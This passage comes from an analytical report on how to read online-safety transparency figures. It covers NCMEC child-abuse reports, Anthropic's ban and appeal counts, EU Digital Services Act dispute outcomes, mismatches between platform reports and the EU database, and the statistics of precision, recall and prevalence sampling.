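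A CyberTipline report can include the image, the conversation, the user's address and the time, which NCMEC can use to sort urgent cases from the rest. In 2025, NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. Amazon's reports all came from one account and named no suspect, so they were relatively easy to set aside. They probably distorted the public statistics more than they hindered police work.

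Reports that look alike are a bigger problem for investigators. Grossman and colleagues describe an officer with two reports, each about a person who uploaded a single abuse image. Investigating one would uncover a child whom the uploader is abusing now, while investigating the other would find nothing further, but the officer can't tell from the reports which to investigate first. As more reports like these arrive, the urgent one may wait longer.

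Sorting can also go wrong. In 2025, Meta and NCMEC created a category for less urgent cases of sexual messages to children, so that these would not go straight to the regional task forces. According to Meta, a coding error at NCMEC sent them there anyway. Meta says that fixing the error in January 2026 cut the number of reports the task forces received about matters other than abuse images by about 45%. A task force that judged its workload by the number of reports would have seen a large improvement, although the fix did not make children any safer online.

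### What would make the counts informative

The most useful addition would be the share of reports that police can act on. NCMEC judged only 49% of the reports from 2022 to be actionable. The rest either lacked necessary information or concerned viral images that many people had already reported. NCMEC's figures for 2025 are harder to use. They include 18.8 million "referrals", which usually contain enough information to act on, and 4.5 million "informational" reports, which lack that information or concern viral images. The total exceeds the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received, so some reports were apparently counted more than once.

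Figures for single companies are clearer. NCMEC gave the Senate Judiciary Committee these for 2025.

| Company | Reports | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million | None had usable location information |
| Snapchat | 752,000 | Police could not use over 80% of those they gave feedback on |
| xAI | 135,000 | Over 90% not usable when first filed |
| Grindr | 111,000 | 4% had any location information, down from 35% in 2024 |
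| Invoke AI | 2,838 | None had usable location information |

The Snapchat figure covers only reports that police gave feedback on. Feedback is optional, and officers may be more likely to send it when a report is useless. A company could also raise its usable share by no longer reporting cases without a location, even though some of those might help identify a victim. The share is therefore most informative when read alongside the number of usable reports.

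Duplicates also inflate the totals. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions over the past 20 years. Each new copy harms that person again, but it doesn't mean there is another child to find. Discord has begun combining its reports into 12-hour batches to reduce duplicates, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Holds Big Tech’s Feet to the Fire*. Its total may fall as a result, which wouldn't mean weaker enforcement.

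The number of newly identified victims comes closest to measuring an outcome. NCMEC says that more than 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material have been identified since 2023. That is small next to 1.5 million reports, but each victim is a real child whom someone can now help. Victim counts would be a poor way to rank companies, because they depend on police work and on what happens to pass through each service. Still, the public would learn far more about what the reports achieve from these counts than from the number of reports filed.

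Some of the faults that Grossman and colleagues found in 2024 have since been fixed. Companies then had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and police often asked for it too late. The REPORT Act extended the period to a year. Pfefferkorn (2024) noted in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, also published free guidance on filing good reports. NCMEC is wary of giving such advice because a court has treated it as part of the government. If a company searched on NCMEC's instructions, the search might be illegal, and judges could throw out the evidence.

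Pressure from Congress seems to have helped too. Grassley opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC had reported that all eight had significantly improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* gives the inquiry too much credit, though. It attributes all the changes it lists to the inquiry, including xAI's resubmission of old reports, which xAI dates to January, three months before the inquiry began.

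There is still little information about what police do with the reports. In 2024, Pfefferkorn called for research with police on how many reports they investigate and how many lead to prosecution. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) had to write to NCMEC to ask how many of the AI-linked reports sent to police in Georgia, his home state, were "actionable". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states how many of its reports were actionable alongside its totals.

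## Bans, removals and appeals: what enforcement counts show

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned about 750 accounts for every report it sent to NCMEC. Most enforcement never reaches the authorities, so bans and removals show much more of what companies do about misuse than reports do. Anthropic also publishes how many bans users appealed and how many it reversed, which lets outsiders test how much the counts reveal.

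### Four half-years of bans at Anthropic

The series begins with figures for the second half of 2024 from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025). The last three columns below are ratios of the company's rounded figures. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that led the company to reverse a ban.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeals per 100 bans | Overturn rate | Overturned per 10,000 bans |
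|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4% | 14 |
| First half of 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 3% | 14 |
| Second half of 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3% | 12 |
| First half of 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 11% | 37 |

The number of overturned bans is the product of three things:

overturned bans = bans × appeals per ban × overturn rate

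Overturned bans rose 25-fold between the last two periods because bans grew 7.9-fold and the share of appeals that succeeded grew 3.2-fold. Appeals per ban barely changed (a factor of 0.97).

The true success rate may be higher still, because the rate in the table is the number of overturned bans divided by all appeals filed, including those not yet decided. Anthropic's help page *Safeguards warnings and appeals* has warned users that replies are taking longer than normal. If a quarter of the 398,000 appeals were still undecided at the end of June, the company would have overturned the ban in 14% of the appeals it had decided.

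### Possible reasons for the eightfold rise

Anthropic's transparency page doesn't explain why bans rose so much, and it didn't explain the 37% fall in early 2025. It also doesn't break the total down by type of violation.

The stated grounds for a ban changed during the series. The first two pages named only the Usage Policy, Anthropic's rules on what people may do with Claude. The page for the second half of 2025 added breaches of the terms of service and use from unsupported regions. This change does not simply explain the rise in bans, because they only doubled in that half-year and the big jump came in the next one, under the same wording. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), the terms already prohibited use in some regions, so the earlier totals may include such bans too.

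Stricter checks are another possible explanation for the record number of bans. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) covered the company's identity checks in April, in the middle of the record half-year. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists being under 18 as a reason for a ban. Banning a 16-year-old who uses Claude for homework would add as much to the total as banning an adult who uses it to write ransomware, although only the second case involves misuse.

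The appeal figures help to narrow down the explanations.

| Possible change | More bans? | Steady appeals per ban? | Higher overturn rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More users, behaving as before | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| A larger share of users attempting misuse | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Better detection | Yes | Yes | Not by itself |
| Mass-produced accounts whose owners never appeal | Yes | No | No |
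| Stricter region or age checks | Yes | Possibly | Yes, if some users could prove they were eligible |
| More mistaken bans | Yes | Possibly | Yes |
| More lenient appeal reviewers | No | Yes | Yes |

Fake accounts alone can't explain the rise, because appeals would have stayed near 52,000 if all the extra bans had fallen on accounts whose owners never appeal. Growth in users, misuse or detection could explain the bans, but not the overturn rate on its own. Stricter checks and more mistakes both fit all three columns reasonably well, and the published figures are not enough to tell them apart. Several of these changes may also have happened at once.

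What the total number of bans measures will change again. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a rule against abusive behaviour toward its models, and the rule took effect on 12 November. It covers only extreme cases of repeated, purposeless cruelty, according to CBS News' *Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model* (2026). The rule will probably add few bans, but they will be for conduct that need not harm any person.

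### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

The figures caused an outcry in China, where many developers use Claude despite the regional restrictions. *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), an article from the technology outlet 新智元, took the 10.5% success rate of appeals as proof that Anthropic would rather punish thousands of innocent users than miss one guilty one. But the rate would also be low if nearly all the bans were correct. The article treats 398,000 appeals as nearly 400,000 people, although it describes one user who appealed three times.

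The appeal figures also don't show that Anthropic gets 89% of its bans right, because only about one ban in 29 led to an appeal, and those cases aren't a random sample. A developer who has lost weeks of work has a strong reason to appeal, while someone who tried Claude once may move to another chatbot. A scammer with 50 spare accounts may not bother, or may appeal every ban because they have nothing to lose. Users must also log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form, which some can't do, and 新智元 describes users who logged in and found no form.

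Let e be the share of bans that are wrong, and a the share of those wrong bans that users appeal. If reviewers always decide appeals correctly, the number of overturned bans per ban is e × a. In the first half of 2026 that was 42,000 / 11.4 million, or 0.37%, so

e = 0.37% / a

Anthropic doesn't publish a, and nobody outside the company can observe it. Each row of the next table fits the published totals equally well.

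| Share of wrong bans that users appeal | Wrong bans | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 84,000 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 2% | 2.1 million | 18% |

The error rate could therefore be far below or well above the 10.5% overturn rate. Reviewers' mistakes widen the range, because the table understates errors if reviewers reject valid appeals and overstates them if they restore accounts out of leniency.

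Comparing periods has the same problem. Overturned bans rose from 12 to 37 per 10,000, which could mean that the error rate tripled. It could equally mean that the error rate stayed constant while wrongly banned users became three times as likely to appeal, perhaps because more of them depended on Claude for work.

### Checking a random sample of bans

A company can measure its error rate by having experienced reviewers judge a random sample of all bans, appealed or not, without knowing how the first decision was made. Suppose Anthropic did this for 2,000 of the 11.4 million bans and found 74 mistakes. The estimated error rate would be 3.7%, plus or minus about 0.8 percentage points, which is roughly 330,000 to 520,000 wrong bans. That would be around ten times as many as were found through appeals.

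The check would add 2,000 cases to the 398,000 appeals the company already receives in six months, increasing the reviewers' workload by half a percent. It would be harder for bans with little evidence to review. 新智元 mentions a user who lost an account 15 minutes after registering, before sending any messages. A reviewer of such a ban would have to judge the sign-up data rather than a conversation. Sampling bans separately by reason would show whether the mistakes come mostly from region checks or from misuse filters.

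Meta already publishes a figure of this kind for its social networks. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the precision of its removals at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. The summary doesn't explain how Meta chose the removals it checked, so it is unclear how far to trust the exact percentages.

Meta also reports the same mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This figure is low mostly because the denominator is all posts. Meta removed less than 1% of them, so the error rate would have stayed below 1% even if every removal had been wrong.

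In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals for a very short time, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). These mistakes, like YouTube's in 2020, would have raised the removal count.

### Disputes that leave the company

Under the DSA, EU users can also take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body, usually for free. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally since the DSA took effect.

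*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body that hears users' appeals, sided with the user in 59% of the 3,000 cases where it could review the content. It made more than 7,000 other decisions by default, without being able to review the content. The 59% figure does not measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because the few users who appeal to an outside body are unusually determined, and because the figure leaves out the default decisions.

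The effect is larger at User Rights, a German body where two of the article's writers work. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings. But in disputes where the platform should have supplied the restricted content, 66% of decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. Where User Rights reviewed the legal substance, it rejected the platform's assessment in 72.1% of cases. This share is still high and is better evidence of mistakes, although it comes from disputes that users chose to bring.

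Account bans are the closest match to Anthropic's figures and the hardest to check. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026) writes that Appeals Centre Europe, which he runs, received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts in a year. It could decide fewer than 150 of them by reviewing the case material, because platforms usually couldn't or wouldn't provide it.

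An overturned decision can also be a decision to leave a post up. Three organisations brought the centre more than 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up, and it disagreed with the platform in 68% of those it reviewed. A platform that removed fewer posts would make fewer wrongful removals but leave up more posts that should come down, so an overturn rate that combines both kinds of mistake can't show whether the platform has become too strict or too lax.

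Winning doesn't guarantee a remedy either, because the rulings aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights recommended in close to 90% of its cases before that body, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms.

### How counting rules change a total

The same enforcement work can produce very different totals, even when every decision is correct. Suppose a company warns all 1,000 users who broke its chatbot's rules. If 300 of them continue, the company removes one file from each and closes their accounts. It can then truthfully report 300 closed accounts, 1,000 users warned or 1,600 actions.

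OpenAI's rules count each action separately and classify warnings as suspensions. Under these rules, the total would be 1,600 actions, including 1,000 suspensions, even though nobody had temporarily lost access. The company's help pages are more precise, distinguishing safety suspensions, which temporarily limit access, from permanent account closures.

There is a reasonable case for counting every action, since each one affects a user who may want to challenge it. But the resulting total isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, which counts accounts. Anthropic's EU report also differs from its ban total because it includes web addresses that an outside search provider blocked at Anthropic's direction, and a blocked address need not correspond to any banned user.

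Social networks' totals combine even more varied actions. Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati found that 89% of YouTube's moderation decisions in late 2025 removed content, while most decisions by X and LinkedIn suspended users and just over half of those by TikTok and Pinterest limited who could see a post. A ranking by number of decisions counts a suspended account the same as a less visible video. Readers also can't always tell what the content was, because Snapchat put 91% of its decisions in an unclear "other" category, and Facebook 70%. The eight networks together put about 240 million decisions in that category.

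Decision dates can also be misleading. According to Trujillo and colleagues, Pinterest's median decision concerned material that was 372 days old. Pinterest's total for late 2025 therefore mostly counts decisions about earlier posts, and a clean-up of old material could look like a new wave of abuse.

### Two official counts of the same decisions

Trujillo and colleagues' comparison of notice-based actions was part of a larger check of platforms' reported figures. They collected all 630 million records that eight large social networks sent to the DSA Transparency Database in the second half of 2025 and compared them with the companies' own reports, looking at user numbers, delays, automation and the origin of each action.

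The largest category was own-initiative actions, which a company takes without an official order or a notice. The table covers those that enforced a platform's own rules.

| Platform | Company report | EU database | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, users' content | 29.95 million | 0.17 million | Report about 180 times as high |
| Snapchat | 19.79 million | 0.69 million | Report 29 times as high |
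| LinkedIn | 4.01 million | 0.15 million | Report 27 times as high |
| X | 20.87 million | None | No ratio possible |
| TikTok | 258.69 million | 169.18 million | Report 53% higher |
| Pinterest | 184.34 million | 168.57 million | Report 9% higher |
| Instagram | 55.92 million | 53.09 million | Report 5% higher |
| Facebook | 171.81 million | 183.87 million | Report 7% lower |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.25 million | 48.98 million | Report 1% lower |

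YouTube has the largest relative gap, and TikTok has the largest absolute gap, at almost 90 million actions. In the two YouTube rows, the company's counts agree almost perfectly for advertisements but differ 180-fold for users' content, so a general inability to count is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Someone who used only the database would conclude that YouTube moderates almost nothing except advertising.

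Late records don't easily explain the gaps. TikTok's records typically reached the database 17.6 days after the decision, so some December actions would have been counted in the following year, but late records from June would have arrived in July and made up for many of them. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate reporting processes caused the mismatched notice figures, and these are a more likely cause of the gaps here too.

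Close agreement between the two versions of a count is reassuring but doesn't prove that the count is right, since both come from the company. Facebook's two totals could match and still include the same wrong removals. The comparison is much more useful for finding unreliable figures than for confirming reliable ones. If YouTube's enforcement count doubled between two periods, an analyst would need to rule out a change in how YouTube fills in its records before looking for a change in abuse.

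### When looser rules lower the count

Removals can fall because a company allows more content, so a fall doesn't by itself show that a platform has become safer. The Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati cites a finding by the organisation Digitalt Ansvar that Meta cut its moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. The centre attributes the fall to changes in policy and approach that Meta announced at the start of that year.

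Some of the 74% drop may come from a change in reporting, because the EU's common template took effect halfway through the year. For example, Snapchat's monthly count of user reports about sexual exploitation of minors fell from 50,000 to about 100 after it adopted a new way of reporting. But Meta's removals also fell worldwide, and the template applies only in the EU. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals dropped by as much as 50%, including those for bullying and hateful content. Meta's policy changes therefore probably explain much of the decline.

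Meta says in its defence that it now makes fewer mistakes. EMARKETER reports that wrongful removals halved between late 2024 and mid-2025. This benefits the people whose posts stayed up, but it doesn't necessarily mean that Meta's judgment improved. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, improves only if mistakes fall faster than removals. A company that goes from 1,000 removals with 100 mistakes to 500 removals with 50 has halved its mistakes, but it still gets one removal in ten wrong.

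Meta also said that the amount of content breaking its rules was largely unchanged in most areas. This is the stronger argument, because it concerns what remained on the service rather than what Meta removed, but its strength depends on which rules Meta measured against. Suppose 100 in every 10,000 posts broke the old rules, and the new rules permit 40 of those. If people kept posting as before, Meta should now find 60 violations. If it still finds 100, posts of the kinds still forbidden have become more common, even though the published figure is unchanged. Where the rules stayed the same, an unchanged figure is much better evidence that the cuts did little damage.

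### What threat-intelligence reports add

Ban totals count every ban equally, so they don't show how severe the harm was. Threat-intelligence reports, in which a company describes cases of misuse it has investigated, provide some information about severity. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a case in which a single subscriber used Claude to build a surveillance platform that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic assessed that the subscriber was a consultant working with the country's intelligence service.

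One well-documented case proves that a kind of misuse is possible, and its details can help other companies look for it. But one case can't establish how common that misuse is, and even hundreds of cases may not be enough.

The largest collection from Anthropic is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, for which Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They recorded 13,873 actions by these users and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which added together the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

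Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, gives a much fuller picture than a ban total. Of the 832 users studied, 560 had sought help with preparations such as writing malware. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement (working deeper into a network after breaking in), and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The number of techniques users employed did not reliably indicate how dangerous they were. The attacker behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 but used about the same number of techniques as many medium-risk users.

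The study covers only bans for hacking, and only those where investigators had enough detail to identify the techniques. The first of these figures therefore doesn't show that two thirds of all banned Claude users were writing malware. Anthropic calls the cases "just a subset" of its bans in that period. It banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, and the study's 832 cases equal fewer than 6 in 10,000 of that number.

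Choosing cases for their detail can also make some kinds of hacking look more common than they are. In an invented example, Anthropic bans 10,000 accounts for hacking, of which 2,000 belong to people writing malware. The malware writers' long coding sessions leave plenty of evidence, so investigators can map 28% of their accounts, or 560. The other 8,000 users mostly ask a few short questions, and investigators can map only 3.4% of their accounts, or 272. Of the 832 accounts in the resulting study, 67% belong to malware writers, compared with 20% of all the banned accounts.

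The same caution applies to the study's most striking trend, the rise in the share of users with a medium or higher risk score from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a shift towards requests for help inside networks that users had already entered. That shift makes a real change in behaviour more plausible. It doesn't support their claim that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because the size of the population outside a selected group can't be inferred from a rising share within it.

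## Detection accuracy and undetected misuse: how to estimate what was missed

To learn how much misuse a company missed, someone has to examine material that the company did not flag. The DSA's common template seems to require this, because it includes recall, the share of all rule-breaking items that a company's software catches. For the second half of 2025, Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52 for its automated moderation. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015 for users' content. Taken at face value, these figures mean that Facebook's software missed almost half of all violations and YouTube's missed nearly all.

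### Perfect accuracy with half the violations missed

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, including decisions to leave harmless items alone. An invented example with one million items, 50 of which break the rules, reproduces Facebook's figures.

| | Breaks the rules | Within the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags it | 26 | 1 | 27 |
| Software leaves it alone | 24 | 999,949 | 999,973 |
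| Total | 50 | 999,950 | 1,000,000 |

accuracy = (26 + 999,949) / 1,000,000 = 0.999975, which rounds to 1.0000

precision = 26 / 27 = 0.96

recall = 26 / 50 = 0.52

The software misses 24 of the 50 violations, but this barely lowers its accuracy because it correctly leaves 999,949 harmless items unflagged. A filter that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 0.99995, which also rounds to 1.0000.

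The real number of violations on Facebook could be far higher than 50 per million items. Facebook reports precision and recall as whole percentages, so it probably rounded accuracy the same way, and an accuracy of 0.995 would appear as 1.00. At that accuracy, with the reported precision and recall, there would be about 10,000 violations per million items, and the software would miss 4,800 of them.

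### How a company could know its recall

A company can easily count what its software flagged, but it has to decide how to look for what the software missed. Suppose users report four of the 24 missed violations in the example. If the company counts only the violations it knows about, it would divide 26 by 30 and report a recall of 87%. If it searched everything, it would find all 50 violations and report a recall of 52%.

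In its template instructions, the European Commission asks companies to report recall "for automatically removed content", but that group excludes violations the software missed, so the wording leaves unclear how to calculate recall. Companies must explain their method in the written part of the report.

The published figures themselves give a clue to the method. For every violation in the tested material, the software makes on average (1 − recall) misses and (recall/precision − recall) false alarms. Together these make up all its errors, so if the three figures describe the same items, the share of those items that broke the rules is

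share = (1 − accuracy) / (1 + recall/precision − 2 × recall)

The first three columns of figures below show the companies' own overall values, collected by Trujillo and colleagues. The last column shows the result of the formula.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of tested items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.96 | 0.52 | At most about 1% |
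| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.97 | 0.73 | At most about 2% |
| YouTube, users' content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | About 7% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | About 74% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | Impossible |

It isn't credible that 96% of posts on TikTok or 75% of posts on X break the rules, so these companies probably tested their software on material that had already been flagged as suspicious. Their recall would then measure how well the software sorts flagged material and leave out violations that nobody suspected. Facebook's recall of 0.52 may be lower than X's 0.99 because its test was harder, not because its software is worse.

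Snapchat's figures for precision, recall and accuracy can't all come from the same test items. With a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.95, accuracy must be at least about 0.90, even if the test contains no harmless items that the software correctly left alone. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or used a different test for each figure.

YouTube's recall figure appears to be a different measure, the Violative View Rate, which is the estimated share of video views that go to videos breaking YouTube's rules. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers the first half of that year, gave no recall for YouTube and used this rate as its indicator of accuracy. The rate was 0.14–0.15% (0.0014–0.0015) in the second quarter. Trujillo and colleagues also note that YouTube entered ranges instead of single averages in this part of the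 template, and Google reports the Violative View Rate as a range.

YouTube may therefore have put its view rate in the field for recall. The match could be a coincidence, but the figure is hard to believe as recall. With the reported precision and recall, the software would flag only about 19 items per million. To account for even a tenth of the 30 million actions YouTube took on its own initiative in those six months, it would have had to check about 160 billion items. If YouTube did enter its view rate, anyone who reads the figure as recall will mistake a low view rate, which is good, for poor detection.

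The same report's accuracy estimate for Google Maps is a better model because it includes the method and the uncertainty. People evaluated a random sample of all user contributions and found that the automated decisions were correct in 88% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 81% to 92%. For Maltese, 72% were correct. The report does not separate the errors into missed violations and false alarms.

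Recall has problems, but it improves on what some companies reported before. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) instead used the share of automated actions that the company later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together. That share doesn't count violations the software missed.

### Estimating prevalence from a random sample

The most direct way to find out what the filters missed is to ignore them and check items at random. If reviewers check n randomly chosen items and find k violations, the estimated prevalence is

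p = k / n

with a 95% margin of error of about 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n). If reviewers find 20 violations among 10,000 items, the estimate is 0.2%, plus or minus 0.09 percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many reviews.

YouTube uses a more efficient version. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube’s Violative View Rate Methodology*, explains that the company samples views instead of videos, so a video that millions of people watched is more likely to come up than one that hardly anyone saw. Software first gives each video a risk score. YouTube then divides the views into four groups by score, plus a fifth for videos without one, and reviewers check a random sample from each group. The overall rate is

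Violative View Rate = sum over the groups of (group's share of all views × share of its sampled views that break the rules)

This lets YouTube check more of the risky views without exaggerating the total. In Barnett's hypothetical example, 0.2% of views break the rules and reviewers check 4,000 views a day. The lowest-risk group makes up 80% of all views but only about half the sample. The daily estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points, compared with 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. A simple random sample would need about 6,800 views to be as precise. Inaccurate risk scores would make the estimate less precise but wouldn't bias it, because people still decide whether each sampled view breaks the rules.

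Over a whole quarter, the margin shrinks to about 0.01 percentage points, but it covers only random sampling error. If reviewers fail to recognise a fifth of the violations they see, the estimate will be a fifth too low no matter how many views they check. Google paid for Barnett's assessment, which found the method statistically sound, but he did not have access to the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions.

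Critics have also questioned what YouTube's violative view rate covers. The article *Youtube violative view rate transparency stat* pointed out that the rate measures videos against YouTube's own rules, which still allowed some obviously troubling videos. The rate also excludes spam, according to Google's *Transparency Report*. A view counts the same whether it lasted two seconds or two hours, and whether the video was mildly abusive or recruited for a terrorist group.

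Even so, the rate reflects people's experience much better than a count of removals does. It fell from 0.72% in late 2017 to 0.18% in early 2021. In 2025 it rose from 0.10–0.12% in the first quarter to 0.14–0.15% in the second, an increase of about a third, which is too large to be due to chance. The rate only partly shows how well Google's automated systems protect viewers, though Google calls it a good indication of this. If people uploaded twice as many forbidden videos and the software kept catching the same share, the rate would double even though the software was no worse.

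### When the measuring method changes

Meta also estimates prevalence by labelling samples, and its reports show that changes in labelling can easily change the estimate. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to better-trained reviewers recognising more violations. Meta gave much the same reason for several increases in the third quarter of 2025. In the following quarter, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta again attributed to changes in reviewer training and workflow.

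Meta deserves some credit for explaining this, since a company that wanted flattering numbers could have left its reviewers untrained. But it means the older, lower figures were probably too low, and nobody can tell by how much without relabelling the old samples.

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest figures.

| Content and service | End of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | Meta's explanation |
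|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Meta's figure of 0.05% for the rise in violent content is in percentage points. Relative to its starting level, violent content rose by about a third on Facebook and by half on Instagram.

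The new models may have reduced nudity, but some of the reported fall could come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence. In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also starting to use AI for this measurement and that its next reports would reflect the change. Meta could settle the question by labeling the same sample with both the old and new methods and publishing the difference.

Under the DSA, the European Commission now also requires companies to report a measure of exposure to illegal or forbidden content, such as its share of all views, in the written part of the template. It also asks, where applicable, how many people such content typically reaches before the company acts. These figures come closer to measuring outcomes than anything in the template's numerical part, but each company can still choose its own measure.

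### Prevalence in private conversations

A chatbot company can sample conversations in the same way. The best-known published figures concern people in distress rather than misuse, but they raise the same measurement problems. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave these initial estimates.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
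|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Among a million weekly users, 0.15% is 1,500 people, whereas 0.05% of messages sounds like much less. Both measures are legitimate, but a company that switched from the share of users to the share of messages could appear to have cut the problem by two thirds. The two suicide figures also use different definitions, because the share of users covers only explicit signs and the share of messages includes implicit ones. The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

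OpenAI gives no margins of error. It warns that for such rare events, small differences in measurement can greatly change the results, and that later figures may not be comparable with these. Expert labels would still leave some doubt, because clinicians judging whether ChatGPT had responded well in such conversations agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

Sampling private chats also requires a person or software to read them. A company can limit the intrusion by having a model label each sampled conversation, strip out personal details and pass on only totals for broad groups. Analysts would then learn what share of conversations concerned fraud without reading any. To protect individuals, such a system usually has to hide very small groups, which may include the rarest and most dangerous misuse. The model will also mislabel some conversations, so its totals need correcting.

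### Correcting for a classifier's mistakes

The correction requires two facts about the classifier. Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of violating conversations that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The flagged share is made up of real violations and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

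Solving this for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier flags 0.2% of conversations, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.999. The true share of conversations with violations is (0.002 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.799, or about 0.125%. Per million conversations, the classifier flags 2,000, but only about 1,000 of those are real violations. It misses about 250 more, so the total is about 1,250 violations.

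The result depends heavily on the specificity, as the next table shows for the same flagged share and sensitivity.

| Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 0.9995 | 0.188% |
| 0.999 | 0.125% |
| 0.9985 | 0.063% |
| 0.998 | 0 |

Even if a classifier is right about 99.8% of harmless conversations, every flag in this case could be a false alarm. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the sensitivity were 0.7 instead of 0.8, the estimate would rise only to 0.143%.

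A company therefore has to know its false-alarm rate precisely. To measure a rate of 0.1% to within 0.05 percentage points, reviewers would need to check about 15,000 conversations known to be harmless. They would also need to repeat the check whenever the classifier or its users changed, because a rate measured on homework questions may not hold for novelists writing about murder.

### When a sample contains no cases

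Random sampling works well for common violations and badly for the rare ones that people fear most. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and find nobody seeking help with a biological weapon. If the true share is p, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest share that would still produce such a result at least 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

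If reviewers find no cases in a sample of 100,000 conversations, the upper limit on the rate is 30 per million. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could mean up to 3,000 cases a day. If the reviewers would recognise only 80% of such requests, the limit rises to about 37 per million. Lowering it to one per million would take a sample of three million conversations with no cases found, even with perfect reviewers.

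Using a classifier doesn't make the estimate reliable. With a specificity of 0.999 and one real case per million, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real case.

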